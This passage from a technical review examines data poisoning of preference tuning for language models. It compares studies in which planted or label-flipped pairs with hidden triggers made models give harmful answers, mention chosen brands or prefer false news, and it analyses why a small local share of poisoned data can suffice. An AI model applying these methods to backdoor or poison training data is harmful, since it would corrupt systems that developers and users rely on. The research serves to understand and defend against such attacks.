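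They then checked how often a reward model trained on each dataset scored a planted answer above the answer that people had originally preferred. The rate rose from 64.7 to 89.8 per cent on the Reddit data and from 22.2 to 87.8 per cent on HH-RLHF. This is weak evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share of the dataset. The final rates are almost equal although the shares differ by a factor of nearly five, but the starting rates were so different that the gain was 25 points on the Reddit data and 66 on HH-RLHF.

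These figures also describe a reward model's scores, not what a language model writes. After one round of training against the reward model, the language model produced the wanted mentions about twice as often in most of the experiments. The ratings don't explain all of that increase, because Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put planted answers among the texts that the language model learned to imitate. When they kept the two sets of training data separate, the effect was weaker.

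The best-known figure, 0.5 per cent, comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In a dataset of 42,537 preference pairs meant to teach harmlessness, they added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, which is called a label flip. They then trained models on the data with DPO. They had to flip 4 to 5 per cent of the dataset to get harmful answers when they picked pairs at random, but flipping only 0.5 per cent, about 212 pairs, had a similar effect when they picked the pairs they expected to have the most influence.

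The lower figure is less alarming because choosing the pairs required access to the model and its training data, which ordinary users of a chat service don't have. The best pairs for one model were also mostly not the best for another. Even the two most similar models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, shared only 22 per cent of their top pairs.

The 212 pairs also had little effect until training had repeated them several times. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and a Llama 2 model with almost no planted data scored about 2. The model trained on the 212 chosen pairs scored 2.09 after two passes through the data and 3.42 after five, about the same as the 3.43 for random flips at 4 per cent. Over five passes, training used the planted pairs more than 1,000 times in total. On the other measure, a score from a reward model trained on clean data, the chosen pairs scored 2.46 after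 five passes, lower than random flips at 4 per cent (3.02) and 5 per cent (4.26).

*SAFER* (2025), a paper about the internal features of reward models, cites a 2024 study with an even lower figure. In that study, whose first author is also named Wu, flipping 0.3 per cent of labels was enough to manipulate a model. The researchers again chose which labels to flip rather than flipping them at random. Without a count or a measure of success, the percentage is hard to compare with the other results, but it suggests that careful selection can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

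### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later studies covered more models and retested the earlier thresholds. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train 22 open models on HH-RLHF, with 3 per cent of the pairs altered to reward mentioning a brand or political subject when the prompt contained a trigger. Averaged over four such topics, the frequency of mentions rose by 0.67 percentage points in the most resistant model, Yi-1.5-9B, and by 81.9 points in the least resistant, Qwen-1.5-14B.

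*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again tested random label flips with a trigger. Under DPO, when only the preference data was poisoned, 2 per cent of the pairs had to be flipped before the model gave harmful answers to all triggered prompts. Flipping 5 per cent had no meaningful effect under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have most often combined with a reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues had cited earlier work that put the threshold for PPO at around 4 per cent, so PPO now looks more resistant than it did in 2024, at least in the small model used for the new results, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters.

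The other change came from Hilel and colleagues, who varied the number of planted examples and the number of ordinary ones separately in their financial-news experiments. The table includes two of their results. Fu and colleagues set the amount of planted data as a share of the dataset, so their row has no count. The counts for Sanderson and colleagues are based on the assumption that their dataset was the same size as the one Pathmanathan and colleagues used, since both came from the same part of HH-RLHF.

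| Source | Model and method | Kind of change | Planted examples | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XL, reward model | Mentions in a chosen tone | 3,500 | 1% | Planted answer scored higher: 64.7 → 89.8% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XL, reward model | Mentions in a chosen tone | 2,000 | 4.6% | Planted answer scored higher: 22.2 → 87.8% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | About 1,700, random | 4% | Harm rating of 3.43 out of 5 |
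| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | About 212, chosen | 0.5% | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
| 2024 study cited in *SAFER* | — | Label flips, chosen | — | 0.3% | — |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, DPO | Mentions after a trigger | — | 3% | Rise of 0.67 to 81.9 points |
| Hilel and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, KTO | False financial news | 1,000 | 33% | Forced-choice score: 26.75 → 85% |
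| Hilel and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, KTO | False financial news | 1,000 | 9% | Forced-choice score: 32 → 73% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, DPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | About 850, random | 2% | Harmful answers to all triggered prompts |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, PPO | Harmful answers after a trigger | About 2,100, random | 5% | No meaningful effect |

Neither the number of examples nor their share of the dataset predicts the result across these rows. About 2,100 planted pairs had no effect under PPO, while a tenth as many had a clear effect under DPO. However, the measures differ too much to rank the results fairly.

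### The same share with very different effects

Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by using one share and one measure for every model. The effects still varied widely, even within a single model. With 3 per cent of the pairs altered, Llama-2-7B mentioned Tesla about 4 percentage points more often, but Donald Trump 96 points more often. The number or share of altered pairs is therefore not enough to predict the size of the effect.

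In a second test, the same researchers altered 5 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback to lower one quality of the answers when a trigger was present. Measured in hundredths of a unit of reward, helpfulness fell by between 21 and 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12. The training method made less difference: on Llama-2-7B, the average drop was 30 points for DPO and between 23 and 29 for four related methods.

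Fu and colleagues also varied the share from 0.01 to 5 per cent and fitted a curve to the frequency of mentions. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the curve was

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the planted share, written as a decimal. This is what they mean by a log-linear relationship: each extra percentage point of planted data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The curve gives the following frequencies:

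| Planted share | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

In Fu and colleagues' results, nearly all of the visible change comes as the share of planted data rises from 3 to 5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the planted word has doubled in frequency, but a user would still see it in only about one answer in 800. This suggests that small shares do not change a model's behaviour substantially, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount can.

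The fitted curve shouldn't be taken too literally either. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it gives a frequency of about 6 per cent at a share of 3 per cent, but the main results list a rise of 65 points at that share. At a share of 5 per cent, it gives a frequency of 140 per cent, which is impossible. Because the dataset stayed the same size, a curve with the number of planted pairs in place of $r$ would fit exactly as well. The curve shows that the effect grows with more planted data, but not whether it depends on the number of planted pairs or their share of the dataset.

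### Adding ordinary examples

In the financial-news sweep, adding 1,000 planted examples to 2,000 ordinary ones raised the forced-choice score from 26.75 to 85 per cent. With 10,000 ordinary examples, the same 1,000 planted ones raised it from 32 to 73 per cent. The planted share was 33 per cent in the smaller dataset and 9 per cent in the larger one, yet the model still chose the false headline in most cases. Hilel and colleagues conclude that adding clean data does not neutralise the planted examples.

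That seems right, but dilution did have an effect. Measured from its own baseline, the rise shrank from 58 points to 41, a loss of about 30 per cent, while the planted ratings' share of the dataset fell by 73 per cent. If each ordinary rating had cancelled a planted one, there would have been no rise at all, because there were ten ordinary ratings for every planted one.

Showing that the share makes no difference is harder, because the scores for 250 and 1,000 planted examples were at most 12 points apart. If the extra ordinary examples had made 1,000 planted ones only as effective as 250, the score might have dropped by about 12 points, as it did. A sweep with fewer planted examples, where the score was still rising steeply, would test dilution better.

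Two features of the set-up also made the ordinary examples weaker than they might be elsewhere. Zephyr-7B had already trained on the collection they came from, so Hilel and colleagues expected them to have little effect. Fresh feedback from real users could change the model more. The researchers also went through the data only once, so adding ordinary examples lengthened the training instead of replacing planted examples. If each update used as many examples as in the animal experiment, 1,000 planted examples in a set of 3,000 would be spread over 91 updates, about 11 in each, and in a set of 11,000 they would be spread over 333 updates, about three in each. The model sees every planted example once in both cases. If a company instead trained for a fixed number of updates on a random sample of its ratings, the model would see fewer planted examples as the pool of ratings grew, so the planted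 share would matter directly.

### The share among similar prompts

The ordinary examples probably also did so little because hardly any of them concerned the same subject. This is an inference, as Hilel and colleagues did not measure it. A thumbs-up for a good recipe should hardly change the model's answer about a stock index. The planted share among ratings of similar prompts may be what matters. For instance, 250 planted ratings among 10,250 are 2.4 per cent of the total, but if they concern a topic that no one else asked about, they are all of the ratings on that topic.

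A simplified case shows how this could work under DPO. Suppose that $k$ judgements prefer a planted answer to an alternative, $m$ judgements prefer the alternative, and all the other pairs in the dataset are so different that they have no effect on these two answers. If $t$ is the margin of the planted answer over the alternative, the part of the loss that depends on it is

$$-k \ln \sigma(t) - m \ln \sigma(-t)$$

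This is smallest when $\sigma(t) = \frac{k}{k+m}$. In other words, the margin settles where the model's implied preference matches the planted share among the relevant judgements. The ratio of the planted answer's probability to the alternative's then changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The number of unrelated pairs doesn't affect this result, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. At $\beta = 0.1$, a planted majority of two to one makes the ratio 1,024 times larger, and a planted minority of one to two makes it 1,024 times smaller. If nobody else has judged the topic, $m$ is zero and the loss has no minimum. The margin then keeps growing until training stops, and its final size depends on how many planted examples there are, how often training repeats them and how large each update is. The local share therefore determines which result training moves toward,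 and the number of examples helps determine how far it moves.

This calculation is only a guide, because real prompts are never completely unrelated and most training runs stop long before the loss reaches its minimum. But it fits an otherwise puzzling result from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who needed much more planted data when they flipped labels without adding a trigger. In Mistral 7B, flipping the most influential 25 per cent of the pairs had the same effect as flipping 50 per cent at random, and even random flips with a trigger worked considerably better than flips of the most influential pairs without one. Fifty per cent of this dataset is more than 21,000 pairs, compared with roughly 2,000 for random flips with a trigger.

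The local share explains this difference well. No ordinary pair contained the trigger, so the planted pairs were the only judgements about prompts containing it. Without a trigger, every remaining pair that taught the model to be harmless counteracted the flipped pairs, which would be in the majority only above 50 per cent. But a harmful request with the trigger still resembles the same request without it, so the ordinary pairs have some influence. That may be why the researchers needed 4 or 5 per cent rather than a handful of pairs.

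Fu and colleagues provide further evidence by changing only the trigger. Across eight triggers, with the planted share fixed at 3 per cent, Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 5 to 97 percentage points. Triggers that didn't fit the surrounding text usually had the largest effects, and one common word had almost none. An odd phrase rarely appears in ordinary prompts, so nearly all the pairs containing it are planted, while a common word also appears in many ordinary pairs. However, another common word worked fairly well, and an odd phrase may also be easier for a model to detect.

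The same principle should apply to a reward model. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes flipping labels only in pairs about one targeted topic, after which the reward model scores answers on that topic wrongly. The description gives no threshold, so it supports the idea that the change stays local but not any particular number.

Souly and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, in pretraining, the number of planted documents needed to change a model stayed nearly constant as the amount of ordinary text grew. Local share could also explain this result if the ordinary text contained almost nothing like the planted documents. The comparison with preference data is loose, because a model in pretraining learns to reproduce the documents, whereas a rating only adds a judgement to an answer.

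A direct test for preference tuning would dilute the planted ratings with ordinary ratings, either on the same topic or on unrelated ones. If the planted share of ratings within a topic matters, adding a thousand ratings of accurate news about the same companies should weaken the preference for false headlines more than adding ten thousand ratings of recipes and poems.

### Proofs that the planted set must be large

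Some theoretical results seem to contradict the idea that a few hundred examples can be enough. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika et al., 2025) studied how many planted pairs someone must add to a dataset to produce a chosen policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises the result as showing that this number must grow in proportion to the original dataset. The share would then be the right measure, because a dataset ten times as large would require ten times as many planted pairs.

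Yang, Xu and Lai themselves proved a related limit for label flips under DPO. Their model of a policy is log-linear, which means that it describes each answer by a fixed list of numerical features and that training only adjusts how much each feature counts. In such a model, flipping one label always shifts the gradient, the direction and size of the push on the weights, by the same amount, whatever the current weights are. That shift can't be larger than $2\beta$, because the features have a limited size. To make training end at a chosen target policy, the flips together must cancel the push that the original data would exert there. The number of flips $|\mathcal{F}|$ therefore satisfies

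$$|\mathcal{F}| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

where $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$ is the size of that push and $\varepsilon$ is how much of it may remain. For example, if the push is 40 and $\beta$ is 0.1, cancelling it completely takes at least 200 flips. It may take many more, or be impossible, because the available flips may not point in the right direction. Deciding whether any set of flips will do is NP-hard, so in general no fast method for it is known.

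In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, models trained with a smaller $\beta$ were easier to change. The bound seems to imply the opposite, since a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker. But $\beta$ also scales the push from each ordinary pair, so it appears in both the numerator and denominator of the fraction and largely cancels, unless a separate penalty on changing the weights dominates. The remaining effect of a small $\beta$ is to let the policy move further from the reference model.

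The bound also suggests why the proofs and the experiments differ. The push $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the original pairs. If many of them oppose the target, the push grows with the dataset, and so does the number of flips needed. But the target may differ from the ordinary result only in features that no ordinary pair involves, such as those of a company that nobody has mentioned. In the log-linear model, more ordinary pairs would then add nothing to the push against the target, and the number of planted pairs needed wouldn't grow with the dataset. This is another form of the local share. The planted pairs would have to be new, because flips can only reverse judgements that are already in the dataset.

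The target in these proofs is also very broad. In Yang and colleagues' version, the trained model has to come close to the target policy as a whole, which fixes its behaviour on every prompt. Planting one headline does not constrain the rest of the policy. It is much less surprising that a fixed share of the data is needed to change a model's behaviour everywhere than it would be for a single headline.

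Researchers don't yet know how far the proofs apply to real language models. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether their attacks are feasible at all for models that are not log-linear, and the experiments of Yang and colleagues use artificial features and features built from Stanford Human Preferences. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly analyzes the fewest label flips needed to steer a reward model toward a chosen target. It assumes an attacker who can change only the labels, and describes this as arguably the most realistic case. The limits on flips are good news for developers facing such an attacker, but a user of a chat service can also choose the prompts.

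### When hundreds of pairs do little

In some experiments, a few hundred pairs were not enough even for a fairly modest goal. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model to write like a particular person. Their method, DITTO, starts from fewer than ten samples of that person's work, called demonstrations. It treats each demonstration as better than anything the model writes for the same prompt and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

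To compare this with ordinary preference data, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B. Training on the 500 pairs did not match DITTO's results with the four demonstrations. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations before collecting pairs to judge, so that its answers would be closer to the desired style. Even then, 500 pairs were not enough to match DITTO.

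Shaikh and colleagues blame the source of the answers. Mistral's drafts were all far from the person's style, so each judgement only picked the less unsuitable of two generic texts. Even five hundred judgements are of little use if the wanted answer is never among the options. In the user-only experiments of Hilel and colleagues, by contrast, every planted prompt supplied the wanted sentence.

Comparing four demonstrations with 500 preference pairs, however, understates how much data DITTO trains on. DITTO generates many pairs from each demonstration by sampling new answers from the model during training, and its results improved as the number of samples per demonstration rose from two to ten. The demonstrations are also whole texts in the desired style, which carry far more information than 500 binary choices. DITTO therefore takes little human effort, but its training data is neither coarse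 nor especially sparse. The comparison also used only one person's writing.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used even fewer pairs. It is a small study, apparently done for a university course, of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The model was given the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and had to continue the poem. The researchers first did ordinary fine-tuning on the sonnets, then applied DPO to pairs in which Shakespeare's own lines were preferred and the model's attempt was rejected. They scored the continuations from 0 to 100 by their character overlap with the original text.

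With 97 pairs the score rose by 0.19 points, and with 65 pairs by 0.28. Repeated measurements before DPO with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.28, so these gains could easily be noise. With 325 pairs the score was below its pre-DPO level at every stage of training. Feng and Yang report that this training was unstable and suggest that the model saw the same 65 prompts too often, with five different rejected answers for each.

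Short training can't be the whole explanation, because the animal experiment made only about 61 updates and still had a large effect on the forced-choice score. But a low learning rate and few updates do limit how far any preference can change a model, and the 65-pair run had both. Its best result came after about 36 updates, at a learning rate roughly a third of the one Pathmanathan and colleagues used, while their runs made more than 2,600 updates in every pass through the data.

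How much the model has to learn probably matters more. To continue a sonnet as Shakespeare did, it must choose the right word nearly every time, and each pair shows those choices for only one poem. A false headline is a single sentence that every planted example repeats. Behaviour that covers many topics can also require little learning. A model that can already both refuse harmful requests and comply with them needs only one general change to comply whenever a trigger appears, which may be why 212 pairs could affect its answers on many subjects.

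How likely the answer was at the start also matters. In the fitted curves of Fu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B without planted data mentions Trump in about 0.8 per cent of its answers and Tesla in 0.06 per cent. The same planted share raised mentions of Trump by 86 percentage points and of Tesla by less than 6. Fu and colleagues suggest that the starting frequency may explain such differences. It can't be the only factor, because Trump also started out more frequent than Tesla in Phi-2, a smaller model, yet mentions of both rose by little more than 1 point.

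More data helps little if the judgements repeat what a model has already learned. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to tell whether two questions have the same meaning, first by ordinary fine-tuning on about 283,000 labelled examples and then with DPO on preference pairs made from the same labels. The DPO stage used more than 4,000 times as many pairs as their smallest sonnet experiment, but accuracy rose only from 89.87 to 90.05 per cent.

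## What one judgement does to the model's probabilities

The amount of data predicts so little because the effect of a judgement depends on the model's probabilities at that point in training, how often training repeats the judgement, and what else is in the dataset. The gradient of the loss shows how each of these matters. It has one number for every weight in the model, giving how fast the loss changes with that weight, and training moves the weights a small step against it.

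### From a preference pair to a change in the weights

Let $t$ be the margin, so that the DPO loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(t)$. When the margin changes, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[-\log\sigma(t)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(t)\big) = -\sigma(-t)$$

The reference model is frozen, so the margin depends on the weights only through the policy's own probabilities for the two answers:

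$$\nabla t = \beta\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-t)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-t)$ sets how strongly the pair counts, and it falls as the margin grows. Before the first update the margin is zero, so every pair has the same strength, 0.5. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) gives the starting factor as $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$.

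The strength falls slowly. If training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's by a factor $F$, the margin is $\beta \ln F$ and the strength is $1/(1+F^{\beta})$:

| Change in the ratio | Strength at $\beta = 0.1$ | Strength at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 times | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 1 million times | 0.20 | 0.001 |
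| 3.5 billion times | 0.10 | 0.00002 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the strength falls to 0.1 only when the margin reaches $\ln 9$, which takes the 3.5-billion-fold change calculated earlier. Suppose that the first update on a pair doubles the ratio and that the bracket has the same effect in every update. Reaching 3.5 billion would then take a little over 70 repetitions of the pair, compared with 32 if the strength had stayed at 0.5.

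The loss itself therefore does little to limit how much one repeated pair can change the model's probabilities. The limits come from the size and number of training steps and from the other pairs in the dataset. This is consistent with the results of Pathmanathan and colleagues, whose 212 selected pairs had little effect after two passes through the data and a large effect after five.

If the answer rejected in a planted pair is the preferred one in an ordinary pair, the ordinary pair's margin is $-t$ and its strength is $\sigma(t)$, so its push against the planted pair grows as the planted answer gains. With two planted pairs for each ordinary one, the pushes balance when each planted pair has a strength of 1/3 and the ordinary one 2/3. This is how training would reach the local balance described earlier.

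The two strengths always add up to 1, which explains a result that Yang and colleagues proved for log-linear policies. Flipping a label removes a push of strength $\sigma(-t)$ in one direction and adds a push of strength $\sigma(t)$ in the other, so the total shift is the same throughout training. In a real network the strengths still add up to 1, but the bracketed term changes with the weights, so the effect of a flip varies.

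Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, give a reason to expect that preference tuning leaves most stored knowledge intact. The KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model is at most $\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gained by tuning. They conclude that the danger to stored knowledge comes from training far past the optimum, not from the shape of the loss. However, for a pair that no other judgement contradicts, the loss has no minimum, so $\Delta r$ has no upper limit and the bound doesn't protect stored knowledge unless the developer stops training early.

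### From a thumbs-up to a change in the weights

The KTO loss gives a similar result for a single rated answer. Let $u = \beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)$, and treat the baseline $z_0$ as a constant within each update, as the method does. A step against the gradient moves the weights in the direction

$$\pm\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

with a plus sign for a thumbs-up and a minus sign for a thumbs-down. The rating sets only the sign of the push, and the push applies to the whole answer.

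The strength here is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.25 at the start and falls to 0.09 when $u$ reaches $\ln 9$. At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching that point again takes a factor of 3.5 billion, this time between the answer's own gain in probability and the baseline. An answer that starts at one in a million can become at most a million times more likely, so if the baseline stays near zero, the strength of a thumbs-up on it never falls below 0.16.

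KTO handles disagreement differently from DPO. Its strength also falls to 0.09 when $u$ is $-\ln 9$, so a rating that the model has come to contradict loses strength, whereas under DPO it would gain strength. If an answer has $k$ thumbs-ups and $m$ thumbs-downs, all with a weight of 1, the total push is proportional to $(k-m)\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$. This never changes sign, so the side with more ratings keeps moving the model until training stops. Under DPO, a two-to-one majority would settle at a balance. This calculation treats one answer in isolation, and in a real run the drift in the baseline and the ratings of other answers would complicate it.

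### How a rating of a whole answer moves a few words

A judgement doesn't identify the words that led to it, but it affects some of them more than others. The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. For each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every word piece in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If the model gives a token a probability of $p$, raising the log probability of the answer pushes that token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$. The push on a token with a probability of 0.05 is therefore 95 times as large as the push on a token with a probability of 0.99.

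Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict once the sentence has started. A thumbs-up for a statement, which is one bit of feedback, therefore mainly raises the probabilities of tokens that the model was unsure about or didn't expect. In a false statement, these will often be the tokens that make it false.

If the two answers in a preference pair begin with the same words, those words contribute the same amount to both log probabilities and cancel exactly in the DPO gradient. The gradient therefore comes only from the first token where the answers differ and the tokens after it. Words that both answers share after that point cancel only partly, because the text before them differs.

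This may have helped the insecure coding habit carry over into written code, because most of the push would have fallen on the one unusual setting. Hilel and colleagues did not measure the push on individual tokens, so this explanation is inferred from the form of the loss.

### Why other prompts move too

If a model were a lookup table with a separate row of probabilities for each prompt, a judgement on one prompt would change only that row. A network uses the same weights for every prompt. Take an update on a pair for prompt $x$, with a step size of $\eta$. To a first approximation, it changes the log probability of any answer $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$ by

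$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-t)\,\big\langle \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x'),\; \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. It is zero when the two lists involve different weights, as they would in a lookup table. When it is positive, the changes that make $y_w$ more probable relative to $y_l$ also make $y'$ more probable. A small overlap can matter if it persists, because an update that adds 0.001 to a log probability makes the answer 2.7 times as probable after 1,000 repetitions.

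*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits this kind of change into three factors: the model's current predictions on the second prompt, the similarity of the two examples measured by the overlap of their gradients, and the direction and size of the push from the loss. The paper illustrates this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of other digits that look similar, especially 9s, but hardly affects images that look different. Over many updates, 4s and 9s reinforce each other, and the network gives "9" a noticeably higher probability for images of 4s.

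The formula is exact only for very small steps, so to add up thousands of them, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this on the digit network and on language models, but they did not prove it.

Ren and Sutherland also measured the effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, training each on 5,000 examples and tracking the probabilities of several kinds of answers to 500 of the prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the models became steadily more likely to answer one prompt with an answer they had learned for another. They suggest that some hallucinations arise this way. During DPO, a judgement on one wording also affected paraphrases that were not in the training data. Paraphrases of the rejected answer lost probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred one.

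A theorem in *Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), gives a formula for this influence when answers are a single token. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and its last layer compares this with a vector for each token to get the logits. A pair's influence on another prompt is proportional to the inner product of that prompt's hidden vector and the hidden vector of the pair's own prompt. When the product is positive, the pair raises the probability of its preferred token relative to its rejected token on the other prompt. Razin and colleagues computed these products for one set of opinion questions in three models, and all were positive. The questions were all on a related theme, so this doesn't mean that a rating of a recipe strongly affects an answer about stocks.

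The best evidence that gradient overlap can spread a change to other inputs comes from Jian and Yang, who worked with models that answer questions about images. They planted preference pairs in which the preferred answer was correct, and changed only the images, too slightly for people to notice. The changes made the pairs' gradients overlap with the direction that would make the model give wrong answers about other, unaltered images. Jian and Yang then trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO and counted how often it gave the wrong answer they had targeted.

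| Question about the image | Planted share | Random changes to images | Changes designed for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | 2% | 2.5% wrong as planned | 79.8% |
| What colour is the car? | 5% | 0% | 66.5% |
| What colour is the traffic light? | 2% | 1% | 98% |

The labels were equally correct in both conditions, so their correctness can't explain the difference. Accuracy on the kind of images used in the planted pairs stayed at 86 per cent or higher. The result also doesn't depend on forced choice, because success meant writing the wrong answer. But Jian and Yang used the model's own weights to design images that overlap, so their experiment shows how large an effect overlap can have without measuring how much ordinary prompts overlap.

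They also proved how far the overlap at the start can predict the outcome. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the average amount by which the model favours the correct answer over the planted one on the target images. After $H$ updates of size $\eta$,

$$\mathcal{T}_H \le \mathcal{T}_0 - H\eta\,(A_0 - \varepsilon_H)$$

where $A_0$ is the initial overlap between the training gradient and the gradient of $\mathcal{T}$. The penalty $\varepsilon_H$ allows for the fact that the gradients change as the model learns, and it grows with every update. If the overlap is large enough compared with the penalty, $\mathcal{T}$ must become negative, which means the preference has reversed. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and gradients that change smoothly. Most language models train with optimisers that rescale each update, so for them the bound is a guide rather than a guarantee.

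### Shared features add up

Since all pairs have equal weight at the start, the first update follows the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. Differences that vary from pair to pair largely cancel in that average, while those that nearly all pairs share add up. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that DPO therefore learns any systematic difference from the first step, even one unrelated to the reason for the judgements (length is the best-known example).

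Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate the problem with five pairs. In two of them the rejected answer is factually wrong, and in the other three it is correct but written in a different style. If all five preferred answers share a style, ordinary DPO pushes the model five units toward that style and only two toward the facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse the preference in the three pairs that differ only in style and give each of them a weight of 2/3. The push toward the style then cancels, because $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$, and the push toward the facts remains.

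In the paper's data, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. Ordinary DPO on those pairs did not improve accuracy, but the paper's corrected version did. The paper proves the cancellation only for the average gradient at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

An early problem with the method shows how much a single shared token can matter. Every answer ends with a token that makes the software stop. In most of the pairs, the reversed preference lowered the probability of the originally preferred answer, including its end token. The model began to repeat itself endlessly, so Yamamoto and Kawahara had to exclude the end token from the calculation.

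The same arithmetic supports the earlier suggestion that planted examples have a strong effect because they all push the weights in a similar direction. Ordinary examples may make up most of the data and still do little to push the weights that way.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

The same formula can be applied to the preferred answer itself. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities. One small step on the pair changes the log probability of the preferred answer by about

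$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-t)\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

where $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is the squared length of $g_w$. The first term raises the preferred answer. The second is a side effect of pushing down the rejected one, and if the two gradients overlap enough it is the larger of the two. The preferred answer then becomes less probable. The margin still grows, because the rejected answer falls even further.

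Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when the loss falls but so does the average log probability of the preferred answers. The lost probability has to go to some third answer, so displacement is harmful only if that answer is worse than the preferred one. The earlier example, in which a model ranks A above B but nearly always writes C, used invented numbers, but Razin and colleagues produced the same pattern in real models with a single preference pair.

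The experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers such as "Yes", "No" and "Never". Each model was briefly fine-tuned on the preferred answers, then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Notable gains |
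|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | No (other spellings), yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Sure (other spellings), Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Yes (other spellings) |

A single judgement is the smallest possible training set and carries at most one bit of information. In the first row, training on it moved nearly all the probability away from the preferred answer. The change in the last row is just as large but harmless, because the new answer still expresses agreement and differs only in the capital letter or the space before the word. Answers with the opposite meaning gained probability when the two answers in the pair were similar.

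This happens because of the vectors in the model's last layer. In a simplified example, each token has a single number instead of a vector, with −1.4 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". A token's logit is its number multiplied by a hidden value $h$ that the model computes from the prompt. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO has to raise $h$, because the number for "No" is 0.4 higher. If $h$ rises by 2, the logit of "Yes" rises by 2, while "No" falls by 2 and "Never" by 2.8. If the probabilities were 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never", they become 0.86, 0.13 and 0.004. "No" has gone from 17 times as probable as "Never" to about 38 times, as intended, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

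The example leaves out one thing, which is that training also changes the tokens' own vectors, and this tends to help the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues' theorem for a single pair of one-token answers includes both effects:

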